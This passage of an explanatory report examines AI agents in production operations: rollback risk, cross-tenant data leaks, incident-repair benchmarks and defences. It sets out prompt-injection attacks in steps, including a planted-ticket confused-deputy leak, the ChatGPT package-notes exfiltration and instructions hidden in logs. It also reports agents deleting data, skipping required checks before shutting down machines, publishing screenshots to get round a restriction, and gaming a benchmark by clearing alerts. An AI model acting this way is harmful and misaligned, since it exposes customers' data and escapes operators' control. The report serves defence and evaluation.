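More frequent changes also make failures harder to undo. Rollback works well when the faulty change is the latest one. If other changes have followed it, returning to the last good version removes them too. Google's engineers call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and warn that a rollback may therefore remove security fixes.

Suppose a team releases ten changes a day and a fault takes a day to appear. Rolling back to the version before the fault also discards the ten changes made since. If one change in 50 is a security fix, and the fixes arrive independently, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. At 40 changes a day, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. When a rollback would remove a security fix, an engineer has to choose between leaving customers with the fault and reopening a security hole. An agent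 that knows only that the old version worked may roll back without noticing the security risk.

Slower releases would reduce this risk but sacrifice much of the speed that companies want from agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods in a canary release to become a bottleneck. Cutting those periods leaves less time for a fault to appear before the change spreads. The automated health checks they propose might find faults sooner, but some faults appear only after hours of real use or when a rare customer action triggers them.

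They also want more precise ways to undo a change. One is the feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the service is running. If each new feature has its own flag, a team can switch off a faulty feature and keep every later fix. But engineers have to build the flag in beforehand, and switching it off doesn't repair data the faulty code has already damaged. Changing a flag is itself a deployment, though it affects less than a rollback does.

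The other method is to "fix forward", which means releasing a correction on top of the faulty version. Google's engineers want AI to write and deploy such patches automatically, because an agent can produce one faster than a person can. The patch leaves later changes in place, but it is written while customers are waiting and has never run in production, whereas a rollback returns to a version that has already worked.

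Neither method would have restored PocketOS's bookings. The agent had deleted data without changing code, so PocketOS had no faulty version to replace or switch off. The closest equivalent to rollback for data is a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, which helps only if someone notices the loss within that time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that lost a rarely used archive might not look for it until the two days had passed.

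## Can data cross between tenants safely?

Companies tend to forbid agents from moving data between tenants outright, while they allow deployments and repairs with approval. The main reason is probably that a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion can save data an agent has deleted, but no delay helps once one customer has read another's records.

The ban also interferes little with daily work, because a support agent can answer almost any question from one customer with that customer's own data. A ban on restarting servers, by contrast, may prolong outages. And the customer whose records would be shared with another tenant takes no part in the conversation, so nobody present has a reason to object to the transfer.

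### One agent with two customers

Suppose a software company runs a support agent for two tenants, A and B. The agent logs in to the company's database with a single service identity, an account that belongs to a program, and that account can read both tenants' records. A leak could then happen in five steps:

1. Someone who can open tickets at tenant A submits one with planted text, which asks for B's records.
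2. An employee at A tells the agent to answer the ticket. The agent reads it, so the planted text enters the prompt together with the genuine question.
3. The agent treats the text as an instruction and queries the database for B's records.
4. The database confirms that the service identity may read those records and returns them.
5. The agent puts the records in its reply on A's ticket, where the attacker reads them.

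The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its own access to tenant B's records on behalf of an attacker who had none. Nobody stole a password, and the database applied its permissions correctly. It could not distinguish this query from a legitimate one because the query arrived under the agent's name and didn't identify who had prompted it.

Four common defences would affect this leak at different points.

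| Defence | Where it would stop the leak | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credential scoped to the caller | At the query, because the agent would hold temporary credentials for A's records only | A caller with rights to both tenants |
| Database rule | When the database selects rows, because it would return only those with A's number | A connection through an account that is exempt from the rule |
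| Separate memory | Nowhere in this case, though it would keep B's facts from an earlier session out of A's conversation | Direct queries to the database |
| Block on outgoing traffic | Only if the agent tried to send the records to an outside address | The reply on the ticket, which the agent has to be able to write |

The scoped credential addresses the confused deputy problem most directly, because it gives the agent no more authority than the employee at A has. It works less well when the caller is one of the software company's own support staff, who may look after both tenants. The company would then have to narrow the credential further, to the tenant whose ticket the agent is handling.

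The database rule is a good second defence if the login process supplies the tenant's number, because the model can't change it. If the number is instead filled in by the agent as part of the query, the planted text could also lead the agent to enter tenant B's number.

### Why a filter on the answers is weaker

A company could instead give the agent access to every tenant's data and filter its answers before they go out. The filter would have to detect tenant B's data in any form the model gave it. A patient's full name is easy to match, but a translation, a summary or a single appointment time may contain nothing that identifies it as B's.

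An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a filter catches 99% of leaks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal might need far fewer attempts.

If permissions keep tenant B's records out of the prompt, the model can't reveal them, however the attacker words the request. This protection works even if the system doesn't recognise the attack. Fu, a researcher LeadDev interviewed, similarly argues that companies should restrict data before it reaches the prompt, because he thinks models may grasp broad organisational boundaries but struggle with detailed rules about who may know what.

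Filters are still useful when the agent has to hold data from both tenants, as it might when working for the software company's own staff. Permissions can also fail if the code that enforces them has a bug.

### Exposures in live services

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that let AI tools work with its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that a bug in the server could have shown its users other organisations' data. The bug was apparently there from launch. Asana found it on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code.

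According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, but only those that the server's users had permission to access. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data, so TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* overstates the evidence when it describes the platform as leaking for a month. Asana apparently couldn't rule out such access, though, since it asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

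In this case, an agent could have asked a legitimate question for a legitimate user and received someone else's data. No agent made a bad decision, and nobody planted any text. A person approving each request would have seen nothing wrong. This is a reason to test the connector itself, for example by logging in as one customer and trying to retrieve another's tasks.

Asana was also late to notify customers who might have been affected, doing so on 16 June, 12 days after it found the bug. Its status notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the interruption as "maintenance". SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana had reset every connection when the server returned on 17 June, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect.

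In April 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to improper authentication in the agent's gateway, which could have let an attacker without an account obtain information over the network, with no action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10, but had already fixed it and listed it as not exploited. The advisory doesn't identify whose information was at risk, so it doesn't confirm a leak between tenants. But the flaw shows a limit of Microsoft's four layers, which mostly restrict what the agent can do and give little protection against an outsider who gets information from its gateway.

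### What researchers have demonstrated

The other well-known cases are demonstrations, in which researchers showed that data could cross without reporting that an attacker had taken any.

The case closest to the two-tenant example involved Supabase, a company that provides databases to developers. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the work of the research group General Analysis. The group imagined a developer who asks Cursor, the coding agent PocketOS used, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains text planted by an attacker. The agent reads the text while connected to the database through a privileged role that is exempt from row-level security, then fetches private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

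In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that its connector bypasses row-level security, but accepts that the connection in the demonstration had privileges too high for those rules to apply. This is compatible with the earlier description, because the rules still applied to ordinary accounts and the agent didn't use one. Supabase also wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

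Supabase had tried to make the model resist planted text. It wrapped query results in warnings not to obey any commands in them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with using a second model to spot dangerous content. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the data into the ticket. But the agent could still read the data and reveal it some other way, and Supabase considers planted text the main danger in that mode too.

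It now advises against ever connecting agents directly to production data. This is stricter than the practice at Microsoft and Amazon, whose agents routinely read live systems. The advice would protect a developer building an application, but a support agent has to read live tickets to be useful.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads text from people it shouldn't trust, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. A support agent has to read text from strangers, so its operator must limit either the data it can reach or where it can send information.

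A demonstration against Atlassian, which makes software for support desks and other teams, fits this pattern. As Willison summarised in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025), an outsider submits a ticket containing planted instructions, an employee asks an AI tool to work on it, and the tool follows those instructions with the employee's privileges. It can then copy internal data into the outsider's ticket. Limiting the tool's credential to the caller's permissions wouldn't have helped much, because the caller was an employee with legitimate access. The tool would have needed a credential limited to the outsider's ticket.

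Companies don't always treat such behaviour as a fault. AdExchanger's *How agentic AI can break in the real world* describes research by AppOmni, a security company, on ServiceNow, which makes software that large organisations use to handle internal requests. Text planted in one ticket led an agent to seek data from someone else's ticket. ServiceNow called this "as designed" and left customers to manage the risk. It had quickly fixed a different flaw that let an attacker impersonate an account holder with their email address. The ticket problem, a confused deputy, is easier to dismiss because every component does what its maker intended.

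TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that in a September 2026 demonstration, Check Point Research, a security research group, moved one user's email data into another user's ChatGPT session. ChatGPT runs code in containers that can't reach the internet directly or communicate with containers from other accounts. But all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, where any container could attach notes to a package and read notes left by others.

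The attacker left instructions there and got the victim to open a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check for them. ChatGPT followed the instructions, took data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the same place. It also answered the victim's question normally, so the victim would have noticed nothing. When the data was too large for one note, the researchers split it into pieces and reassembled them in the other account.

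OpenAI has since closed that path. The demonstration shows why blocking outgoing traffic isn't enough to separate tenants. The data crossed through a service that OpenAI had provided for an unrelated purpose and that both accounts were allowed to use, so it never had to go from the victim's container to an outside address.

### Routes that nobody listed

Two of Microsoft's early failures show how data can leave without an attacker. In one, an agent sent a screenshot to an outside text-reading service. Microsoft's engineers had told the agent in its prompt not to send data out, but the network allowed the connection. In the other, a customer's secret was stored in memory. Data did not cross between tenants in either case.

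The secret spread beyond the agent's memory to investigation notes and to the sub-agents it directed. No procedure for replacing old credentials covered the notes or the memory. A list of forbidden destinations wouldn't have prevented this, since saving notes was part of the agent's normal work.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports a much larger exposure, found by Glow, a security company. Developers like to attach screenshots to pull requests, but GitHub's command-line tool can't attach them in private repositories. Agents got round this by putting the images in public repositories and linking to them. The screenshots showed unreleased products, client information and financial data. In 93% of cases the public repository belonged to the developer's own account, so an employer checking only its company account would not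 have found it. This exposed data to the public but, again, did not transfer it between tenants.

Agents that use a hosted model also send what they read to the company that runs the model. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file but read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, it sent the contents, including production passwords, to an outside AI service.

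Security companies found both of these incidents and sell products to prevent them. IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double* reports figures from Netskope, which also sells such products. The average organisation went from 12 to 31 cases a week in which an AI service returned information that the user or agent had no right to see. These figures don't measure leaks between tenants, and they would rise with AI use even if the services got no worse.

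*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, then works out which of them eight arrangements of controls would check. An ordinary gateway, placed between the agent and its tools, checks only the tool calls that the agent sends through it. Blocking direct network connections closes one more path. Five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. These include background programs that keep running after a tool call ends and local programs that relay a request onward.

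Kernel monitoring observes almost everything but doesn't record content. For example, it could show that an agent had sent something to a package server, but not whose data it was. Toyoda and colleagues derived most of these results by analysis and tested only four of the 15 paths. The list of paths may also be incomplete, but a company can use it to check which ones its own controls cover.

### Tracking where data came from

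Permissions control what an agent may read. Information-flow control also tracks the data after the agent reads it and limits where it may go. Each piece of data has a label listing who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result's label lists only the readers who appear on both original labels.

In the two-tenant example, A's ticket has the readers {A, operator} and B's record has {B, operator}, where the operator is the software company. A reply that draws on both has the readers

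{A, operator} ∩ {B, operator} = {operator}

so the system refuses to post it where A can see it. The label stays even if the model translates the record or removes the names, which is where a filter on the answer would struggle. The operator can still use the combined data for its own statistics, unless a contract forbids that.

The drawback is that labels become stricter as an agent reads more. If the agent has read both tenants' records in one session and the system can't tell which ones influenced a sentence, the system has to treat the sentence as drawing on both. The agent may then be unable to answer tenant A's question about A's own invoice. Using a separate session for each tenant avoids most of this problem.

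CaMeL, a system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates planning from reading. Supabase recommends it to companies running their own models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read the ticket, look up the customer's invoice, draft a reply". A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the ticket and supplies only the values the program needs, such as an invoice number. Text planted in the ticket can't add a step that searches B's records, because the program is already written when the second model reads the ticket.

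The text might still make the reading model return one of B's invoice numbers, and the program would then look up the wrong invoice. To guard against this, the software that runs the program checks the labels before each tool call and can block a call that would put B's invoice in a reply to A.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

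RTBAS, another system from 2025, labels data and tries to work out which earlier pieces influenced each tool call. When it can't establish that a call is safe, it asks the user. Its developers reported that it stopped all the targeted attacks on AgentDojo and lost only 2% of task performance under attack. The 2% figure isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's, because it measures performance during attacks and RTBAS relies on users to answer confirmation requests.

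Both results are encouraging, but they come from a benchmark, the weakest kind of evidence on Zhao and colleagues' scale. AgentDojo's tasks mostly concern one person's accounts, so they don't show how many ordinary tickets a support agent would fail to answer under these rules. Attackers also adapt to defences, and Toyoda and colleagues found only one published test of a policy-based control against an attack adapted to it. That test used a single attack template against Progent, which sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and the defence held. Information-flow control also depends on correct labels. If a connector with a bug like Asana's delivered B's data labelled as A's, the control would let it through.

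### Whose instruction counts

Companies also have a legal reason to forbid these transfers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the support example, A and B are typically controllers of their own customers' data, and the software company is a processor for both. Article 28 requires a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law obliges it to do otherwise.

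Moving B's personal data to A therefore needs an instruction from B. A request from A isn't enough, and text planted in a ticket has no authority even if a model acts on it. If the software company decided on its own to use B's data for A's benefit, under Article 28 it would be a controller for that use and would need its own legal justification. Even if B gives the instruction, B also needs a lawful reason to disclose the data.

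Article 28 doesn't require a person to approve each transfer. B could give a documented instruction in advance for a whole category, such as sending a patient's file to clinic A whenever the patient moves there. Like the rules on changes to production, Article 28 does require an authorization that someone can check later, so an agent's own judgement that B would probably agree isn't enough.

The same article also applies to some of the less visible copies that agents make. A processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If Microsoft's agent had sent a customer's personal data to the free text-reading service, Microsoft would probably have had no such authorisation. When the contract ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. That is hard if facts from the data remain in an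 agent's memory and nobody has recorded where they came from.

Article 33 also requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. Whether Asana's 12 days would have been too long depends on what personal data other customers could see and when Asana learned of the exposure. The public accounts don't establish either.

The GDPR covers only personal data, but contracts can protect other data too. A manufacturer may care most about its prices or designs, which might not identify anybody. Its contract may forbid the software company from combining its data with other customers' data, even for anonymous statistics, or from storing it outside certain countries. An agent can't infer these limits from a database's permissions, so the company has to turn them into rules that software can enforce.

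### Transfers that customers ask for

A complete ban on moving data between tenants would block some transfers that customers need. When one clinic buys another, the staff need both clinics' patient records in one place. A company that reorganises may want to move a department's data to a new account. Two hospitals that treat the same patient may agree to share test results. In each case, someone with authority over the data has a good reason to move it.

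A company can handle these transfers with a fixed pipeline, a program that engineers have written and reviewed for one kind of transfer. The engineers set the source, the destination and the fields to copy before the program runs. Nothing in the records can change these settings, because the program copies text without interpreting it as instructions. An agent that decided which records seemed relevant as it ran would lack that protection.

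Suppose clinic A buys clinic B, which has 40,000 patient records. The agreement excludes the records of 300 patients who are moving to another provider, so the pipeline should copy 39,700. If a dry run predicts 40,000, the exclusion has failed, and the job stops before any record is copied. If the count is right, the pipeline copies the records to a holding area that neither clinic's staff can open. Someone then checks a sample and confirms that none of the 300 are there. Up to this point the company can delete the copy and start again. The disclosure becomes irreversible only when A's staff get access, so the final approval should come just before that.

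The check has to compare patient identifiers as well as record counts, because the pipeline could leave out the wrong 300 patients and still copy 39,700 records.

An agent can help with much of this work without moving real data between tenants. If the two clinics record allergies differently, for instance, an agent could propose code to convert one format to the other and test it on invented patients. Engineers would review the code as they review any other change. The agent might also start the finished job, as a script could, provided that it can't alter the source, the destination, the fields or the list of exclusions.

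Fixed mechanisms for sharing can also have flaws. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes one that the security company found in Azure Data Explorer, a Microsoft service for analysing large amounts of data. An attacker could build a dashboard with malicious queries in their own tenant, then abuse the dashboard-sharing feature to steal another organisation's private data. The flaw didn't depend on an AI agent. Reviewers of a transfer pipeline therefore need to test what a hostile customer could make it do, as well as whether it copies the right records.

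## Can an agent diagnose well enough to repair?

Incident repair differs from moving data between tenants because waiting prolongs an outage and many mistakes can be undone. Whether an agent should make repairs alone therefore depends heavily on how often it gets them right.

To repair an incident correctly, an agent has to find the cause, choose a repair, and carry it out without causing further harm. Suppose an application keeps running out of memory because this morning's release introduced a leak. A restart might help for an hour, while a rollback would remove the leak. If the agent chooses a restart, it can limit the harm by restarting one machine at a time so that the others keep serving customers. The figures that Google and AWS have published are mostly about finding the cause.

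### Figures from Google and AWS

When engineers at Google declare an incident, a system reads monitoring data, logs, playbooks and records of similar incidents, then suggests one likely cause and a way to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that these suggestions cut the average time it takes to stop the harm to users (mean time to mitigate) by 10%. They measured this in an A/B test, which compared incidents handled with and without the suggestions, so a run of easy incidents is unlikely to explain the reduction.

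Another Google system builds a dashboard for each incident. It draws on more than a hundred automated troubleshooters that product teams wrote, and looks for a recent release, experiment or capacity change that might have caused the incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cuts the time spent on the incidents it supports by about 44%, but they don't say how they made the comparison. Teams probably write troubleshooters for the faults they know best, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. Engineers can also start repairs from the dashboard, so some of the time saved may come from that rather than from better diagnosis.

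An engineer still decides on the repair with both systems. The A/B test falls short of grade E4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale because Google reports only the time saved, not any harm.

In a post on automated repair, AWS writes that customers and partners who previewed its DevOps Agent reported "up to 75% lower MTTR, 80% faster investigations, and 94% root cause accuracy". MTTR is the average time to repair. "Up to" may apply to all three figures, which would make 94% the best reported result rather than the average.

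AWS doesn't say how many investigations the figure covers. If the agent was right in 16 of 17 cases, its measured accuracy was 94%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to nearly 100%. AWS doesn't say who judged the answers or how exact they had to be. "The database was overloaded" and "this table's fixed capacity was too small for the promotion" may both describe the same outage, but an engineer would know what to change only from the second. AWS also doesn't compare the agent with engineers who investigated the same incidents.

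### One planted fault from start to score

A benchmark avoids most of these problems because the testers plant the fault and so know its cause. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 such problems on running cloud applications with simulated customers. One of them uses an online shop made up of many small services:

1. The benchmark removes a setting that the shop's front end needs in order to send requests.
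2. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces of individual requests, and it can run commands that inspect or change the system. Nobody tells it which service is faulty.
3. The agent submits a diagnosis in words. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the right service and avoided blaming healthy ones. To pass, a diagnosis needs seven of the nine.
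4. The agent then tries to repair the shop, without learning whether its diagnosis passed.
5. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

Clark and colleagues had a human expert mark 100 diagnoses independently, and the language model agreed with the expert on 95 of them.

Two agents got the cause of this fault wrong in every run. Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, blamed another service's low memory limit. Claude Code blamed the system that records the traces. Neither ever inspected the front end. An agent that settles on the memory limit will then raise it, which changes an unrelated service and leaves the shop broken. Clark and colleagues call this kind of diagnosis greedy because the agent accepts the first plausible fault it finds and reads later evidence as support for it.

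### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. They then repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which about 60 overlapping faults arrive in one run. The table gives the best score in each column, so the scores in a row may belong to different agents.

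| Test | Cause found | Fault repaired | Both, on the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym without noise | 72.6% | 78.5% | 60.7% |
| SREGym with noise | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| SRE-Marathon | 49.1% | 2.4% | 2 of 59 faults in one run |

In SREGym, some agents repaired more faults than they correctly diagnosed. In runs without noise, Stratus using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed the fault 61.5% of the time, repaired it 78.5% of the time, and did both 54.8% of the time. In the other 23.7% of runs, it repaired the fault after a wrong diagnosis. These runs made up about 30% of its successful repairs.

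An agent can sometimes repair a fault it has misdiagnosed. Some remedies, such as a restart, work for many causes, so the agent can match a remedy to a symptom without understanding the fault. It can also notice that the fault persists and try something else. Stratus, which can undo a failed attempt, made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

Retrying is sensible in a test, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but in production every attempt changes a live service. SREGym scores the state of the system at the end, so an agent that disrupts customers twice before it finds the fix gets the same credit for repair as one that succeeds on the first try.

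A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair either. The agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of correctly diagnosed runs, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. If AWS's agent really finds 94% of causes and then repairs the faults at those rates, it would diagnose and repair 64% to 84% of incidents.

Success also depends on the kind of fault. SREGym includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, and Stratus repaired 83% of them. SREGym is meant to remove weaknesses in these older benchmarks, where an agent could find the program causing the fault and switch it off. In ITBench, a loop that kept restarting services could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

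Stratus both diagnosed and repaired the fault only 17.9% of the time on 13 problems of kinds new in SREGym, compared with 63.7% on the older problems. One of the new problems is a disk that returns intermittent errors. In nine runs without noise, three agents never identified the disk as the cause. They blamed the application's software or its workload, and none of them ran the disk checks that an engineer would normally try. Thirteen problems are too few for precise comparisons, though. Claude Code did better on them with noise than without, which is more likely chance than a benefit of noise.

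The model matters a great deal. Stratus repaired only 40.4% of the problems with Kimi K2.5, a cheaper model from Moonshot AI. The strongest models in these tests, Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, already have successors, so current agents may well score higher.

### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

Real outages rarely arrive one at a time on a quiet system. The SRE-Marathon benchmark starts faults at an increasing rate for an hour, and about six are active at once on average. The agent gets a 110-second turn every two minutes. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so the agent has about two to six turns to notice it, find the cause and repair it.

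That time limit probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks. In SREGym, the fastest agent averaged more than six minutes per problem, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged nearly 13. At that speed, an agent would miss many of SRE-Marathon's faults even if its approach was correct. Few companies can count on a fault to disappear after 12 minutes, so the 2.4% probably understates what these agents would eventually repair. When Tian and colleagues kept five faults open until the end of a shorter run, a simple agent repaired half of them, and with ten faults it repaired 18%. The shorter runs also differed from the long ones in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the decline.

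An agent can find the right service and still fail to repair it in time. In two runs with the same kind of fault, a deployment pointed to a wrong version of a program and needed a rollback. One agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered before the benchmark removed the fault. Claude Code, working on a different application, identified the affected service but made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a third that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

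Most agents that acted struggled to choose the right repair. They made more than half of their changes to services with an active fault, but rarely fixed the fault. ReAct, a simple agent, made 46 changes in three runs, and 44 of them targeted faults that it never repaired.

Tian and colleagues also tested a runbook, a fixed table that matches each kind of alert to an action and uses no language model. For instance, it rolls a service back when errors rise and restarts one that keeps failing. The runbook had the highest repair rate of any method, 2.4%, and the second-highest overall score, 33.5 out of 100. The method with the highest overall score, 41.3, also used fixed rules to group alerts. A company considering an agent for repairs should therefore test it against a plain script, which is cheaper and easier to review. Both models tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are budget models, and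 a stronger one might beat the runbook by more.

### Repairs that make an outage worse

SRE-Marathon is unusual because it measures harm as well as success. Tian and colleagues first run the faults with nobody acting and count the requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds. They then run the same faults with an agent in charge and compare the counts. If there are 240 bad requests without the agent and 300 with it, the result is 300 ÷ 240, or 125%. A result above 100% means customers would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

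The results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%. Five of the nine agents left customers worse off with Kimi K2.5, but only one did with GPT-5.6 Luna, and only slightly. The runbook scored 111.0%, so an action can do harm even when engineers wrote the rule for it in advance.

These figures are less precise than they look. An agent called ORBIT changed nothing, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Another agent, OpsMem, made only five changes in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124.3%. Either one of those changes did a lot of damage or the measure can vary by 20 points or more by chance, and it is hard to tell which with only one recording of the untouched system for comparison. The results are a reason to measure harm whenever an agent has write access, but they can't show how often agents make an outage worse.

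Tian and colleagues also count changes to services outside the incident the agent says it is repairing. These changes made up 21.7% of ReAct's actions with one model and 34.9% with the other, while several agents made none. Such changes aren't always harmful, but they could break a healthy service. No agent attempted any of the forbidden operations, such as reading protected secrets.

A correct repair can do harm while it takes effect. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers have to work out a new configuration and then roll it out without causing temporary disruption. The risk arises because, for a time, some machines follow the old settings and others the new ones. A test that looks only at the final state would miss such disruption.

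Neither benchmark gives an agent credit for correctly deciding not to act. Every SREGym problem contains a fault, and an agent in SRE-Marathon earns points only by moving faults towards repair. In production, an agent should sometimes stop and call a person, as Microsoft's agent should have done before it mistakenly shut down virtual machines.

### The two missing checks

According to Microsoft, the logging service became unavailable after the third of the five required checks. A check without a result hasn't passed, so the agent's instructions no longer permitted the shutdown.

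The remembered case that the agent relied on instead may have been accurate, but it concerned an earlier incident, and the checks were meant to find out whether this one was different. The loss of logging might also have been a symptom of a wider fault, which was a reason to trust the comparison with the earlier incident less.

Microsoft doesn't say what the checks covered, who was using the machines or what effect the shutdown had. Even if nobody noticed, the decision was wrong, because the agent had no current evidence that the shutdown was safe. A score based only on the outcome would have counted a lucky shutdown as a success.

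Luck of this kind could also reinforce the mistake. Suppose each of the two missing checks would have stopped 2% of shutdowns, independently of the other. An agent that skipped both would make an unsafe shutdown in 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of cases. In the other 96%, nothing would go wrong, and the agent could store each case as another memory of a safe deallocation, so its support for skipping the checks would seem to grow. The true risk might be higher than 4%, since logging is more likely to fail when other things are failing.

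An outside program that enforces the five checks, as AWS's Greenlight might, would also have to require recent results. Microsoft's engineers now ask in their design reviews whether an action reliably goes to a person when the evidence for it is missing, out of date or ambiguous.

### Evidence in the middle of an outage

Agents repair systems when information about those systems is at its worst. The tools that collect logs and metrics often run on the same machines and networks as the services they monitor, so one fault can damage both. Different faults may also produce the same symptoms. In SRE-Marathon's three applications, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

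An agent's evidence can also go out of date while it investigates, as happened to Enactor A in the DynamoDB outage. In SREGym, agents ran 19 to 28 read commands on average before they changed anything, so their first readings could be several minutes old by then.

A wrong repair also spreads further during an outage because the system has less spare capacity. For example, a traffic drain that is safe at a quiet hour can overload the remaining cells at a daily peak.

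In one SREGym problem, a small disturbance uses up all of an application's spare capacity. The application handles hotel bookings and receives 3,000 requests a second. Its services give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and then retry it up to 30 times. When a brief shortage of processing power slows the calls, they all time out and the services retry them. In the worst case, each second's 3,000 requests turn into 93,000 attempts (3,000 × 31). That load keeps the application slow after the shortage has ended.

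An agent that looks for the original shortage will find that it has gone. If the agent decides that one slow machine is faulty and removes it, the remaining machines also receive its share of the retries. Clark and colleagues found that agents usually spotted a faulty setting in problems of this kind, but never worked out how it combined with a shortage of resources to prolong the failure. In one run, the agent blamed a network delay that didn't exist and proposed repairs for it. Agents still sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the backlog of retries.

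### Instructions hidden in a log

Some of the text in a company's logs is written by outsiders. A web server typically records the address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and a login system may record the username someone typed. Anyone who can send a request can therefore put a sentence into the log without breaking into anything. An attacker can use this for prompt injection against an agent that reads the log while investigating an incident.

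Microsoft's engineers observe that when a command reaches production, "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command". Limiting what an agent can do therefore helps against both. A company can also screen text before the agent acts on it.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested such a guard for an agent that handles security alerts. The guard uses extra calls to a language model to check text before the agent's model sees it and to check the answer afterwards. The test used 200 hostile prompts hidden in text that looked like logs, and 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the guard, the model recognised 50 of the 200 hostile texts (25.0%). With the guard, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and blocked one harmless line.

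The extra checks raised the median response time from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds on the researchers' single desktop-class machine. Koutidis and colleagues consider this delay acceptable when a person approves each action anyway, but too slow for a check that has to run inline, such as one on every login. Agents in SREGym needed 19 to 28 steps before their first repair, which would take roughly four and a half to six and a half minutes if every step were guarded. Koutidis and colleagues also tried a small, fast model that passed only suspicious texts to the full guard. The median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

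All 200 hostile texts came from general collections of prompts written to make chatbots misbehave, some of them disguised with encoded or altered characters. An attacker who wanted an agent to shut down a server might write something that looks much more like a normal log entry. The guard could also miss false evidence, because it looks for instructions. For example, an outsider might make a healthy service look broken by sending many requests that fail in the same way.

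In a separate live test, Koutidis and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack and let the agent propose responses from a short fixed list, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user. The agent made 41 proposals, all of which needed a person's approval, and nobody carried any out. In 36 cases it correctly proposed to block the attacker's address. In another case it proposed to stop a program but took the program's identifier from the wrong field, and the software would have rejected the value as malformed. When an attacker was using a valid account, the agent proposed four times to block an address and never proposed to disable the account.

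The fixed list kept the agent from inventing commands, but not from choosing the wrong one. Similarly, if hidden text led the agent to block an important customer, checking the address's format wouldn't prevent it, because the customer's address would pass just as the attacker's would.

### Familiar faults and the cost of waiting

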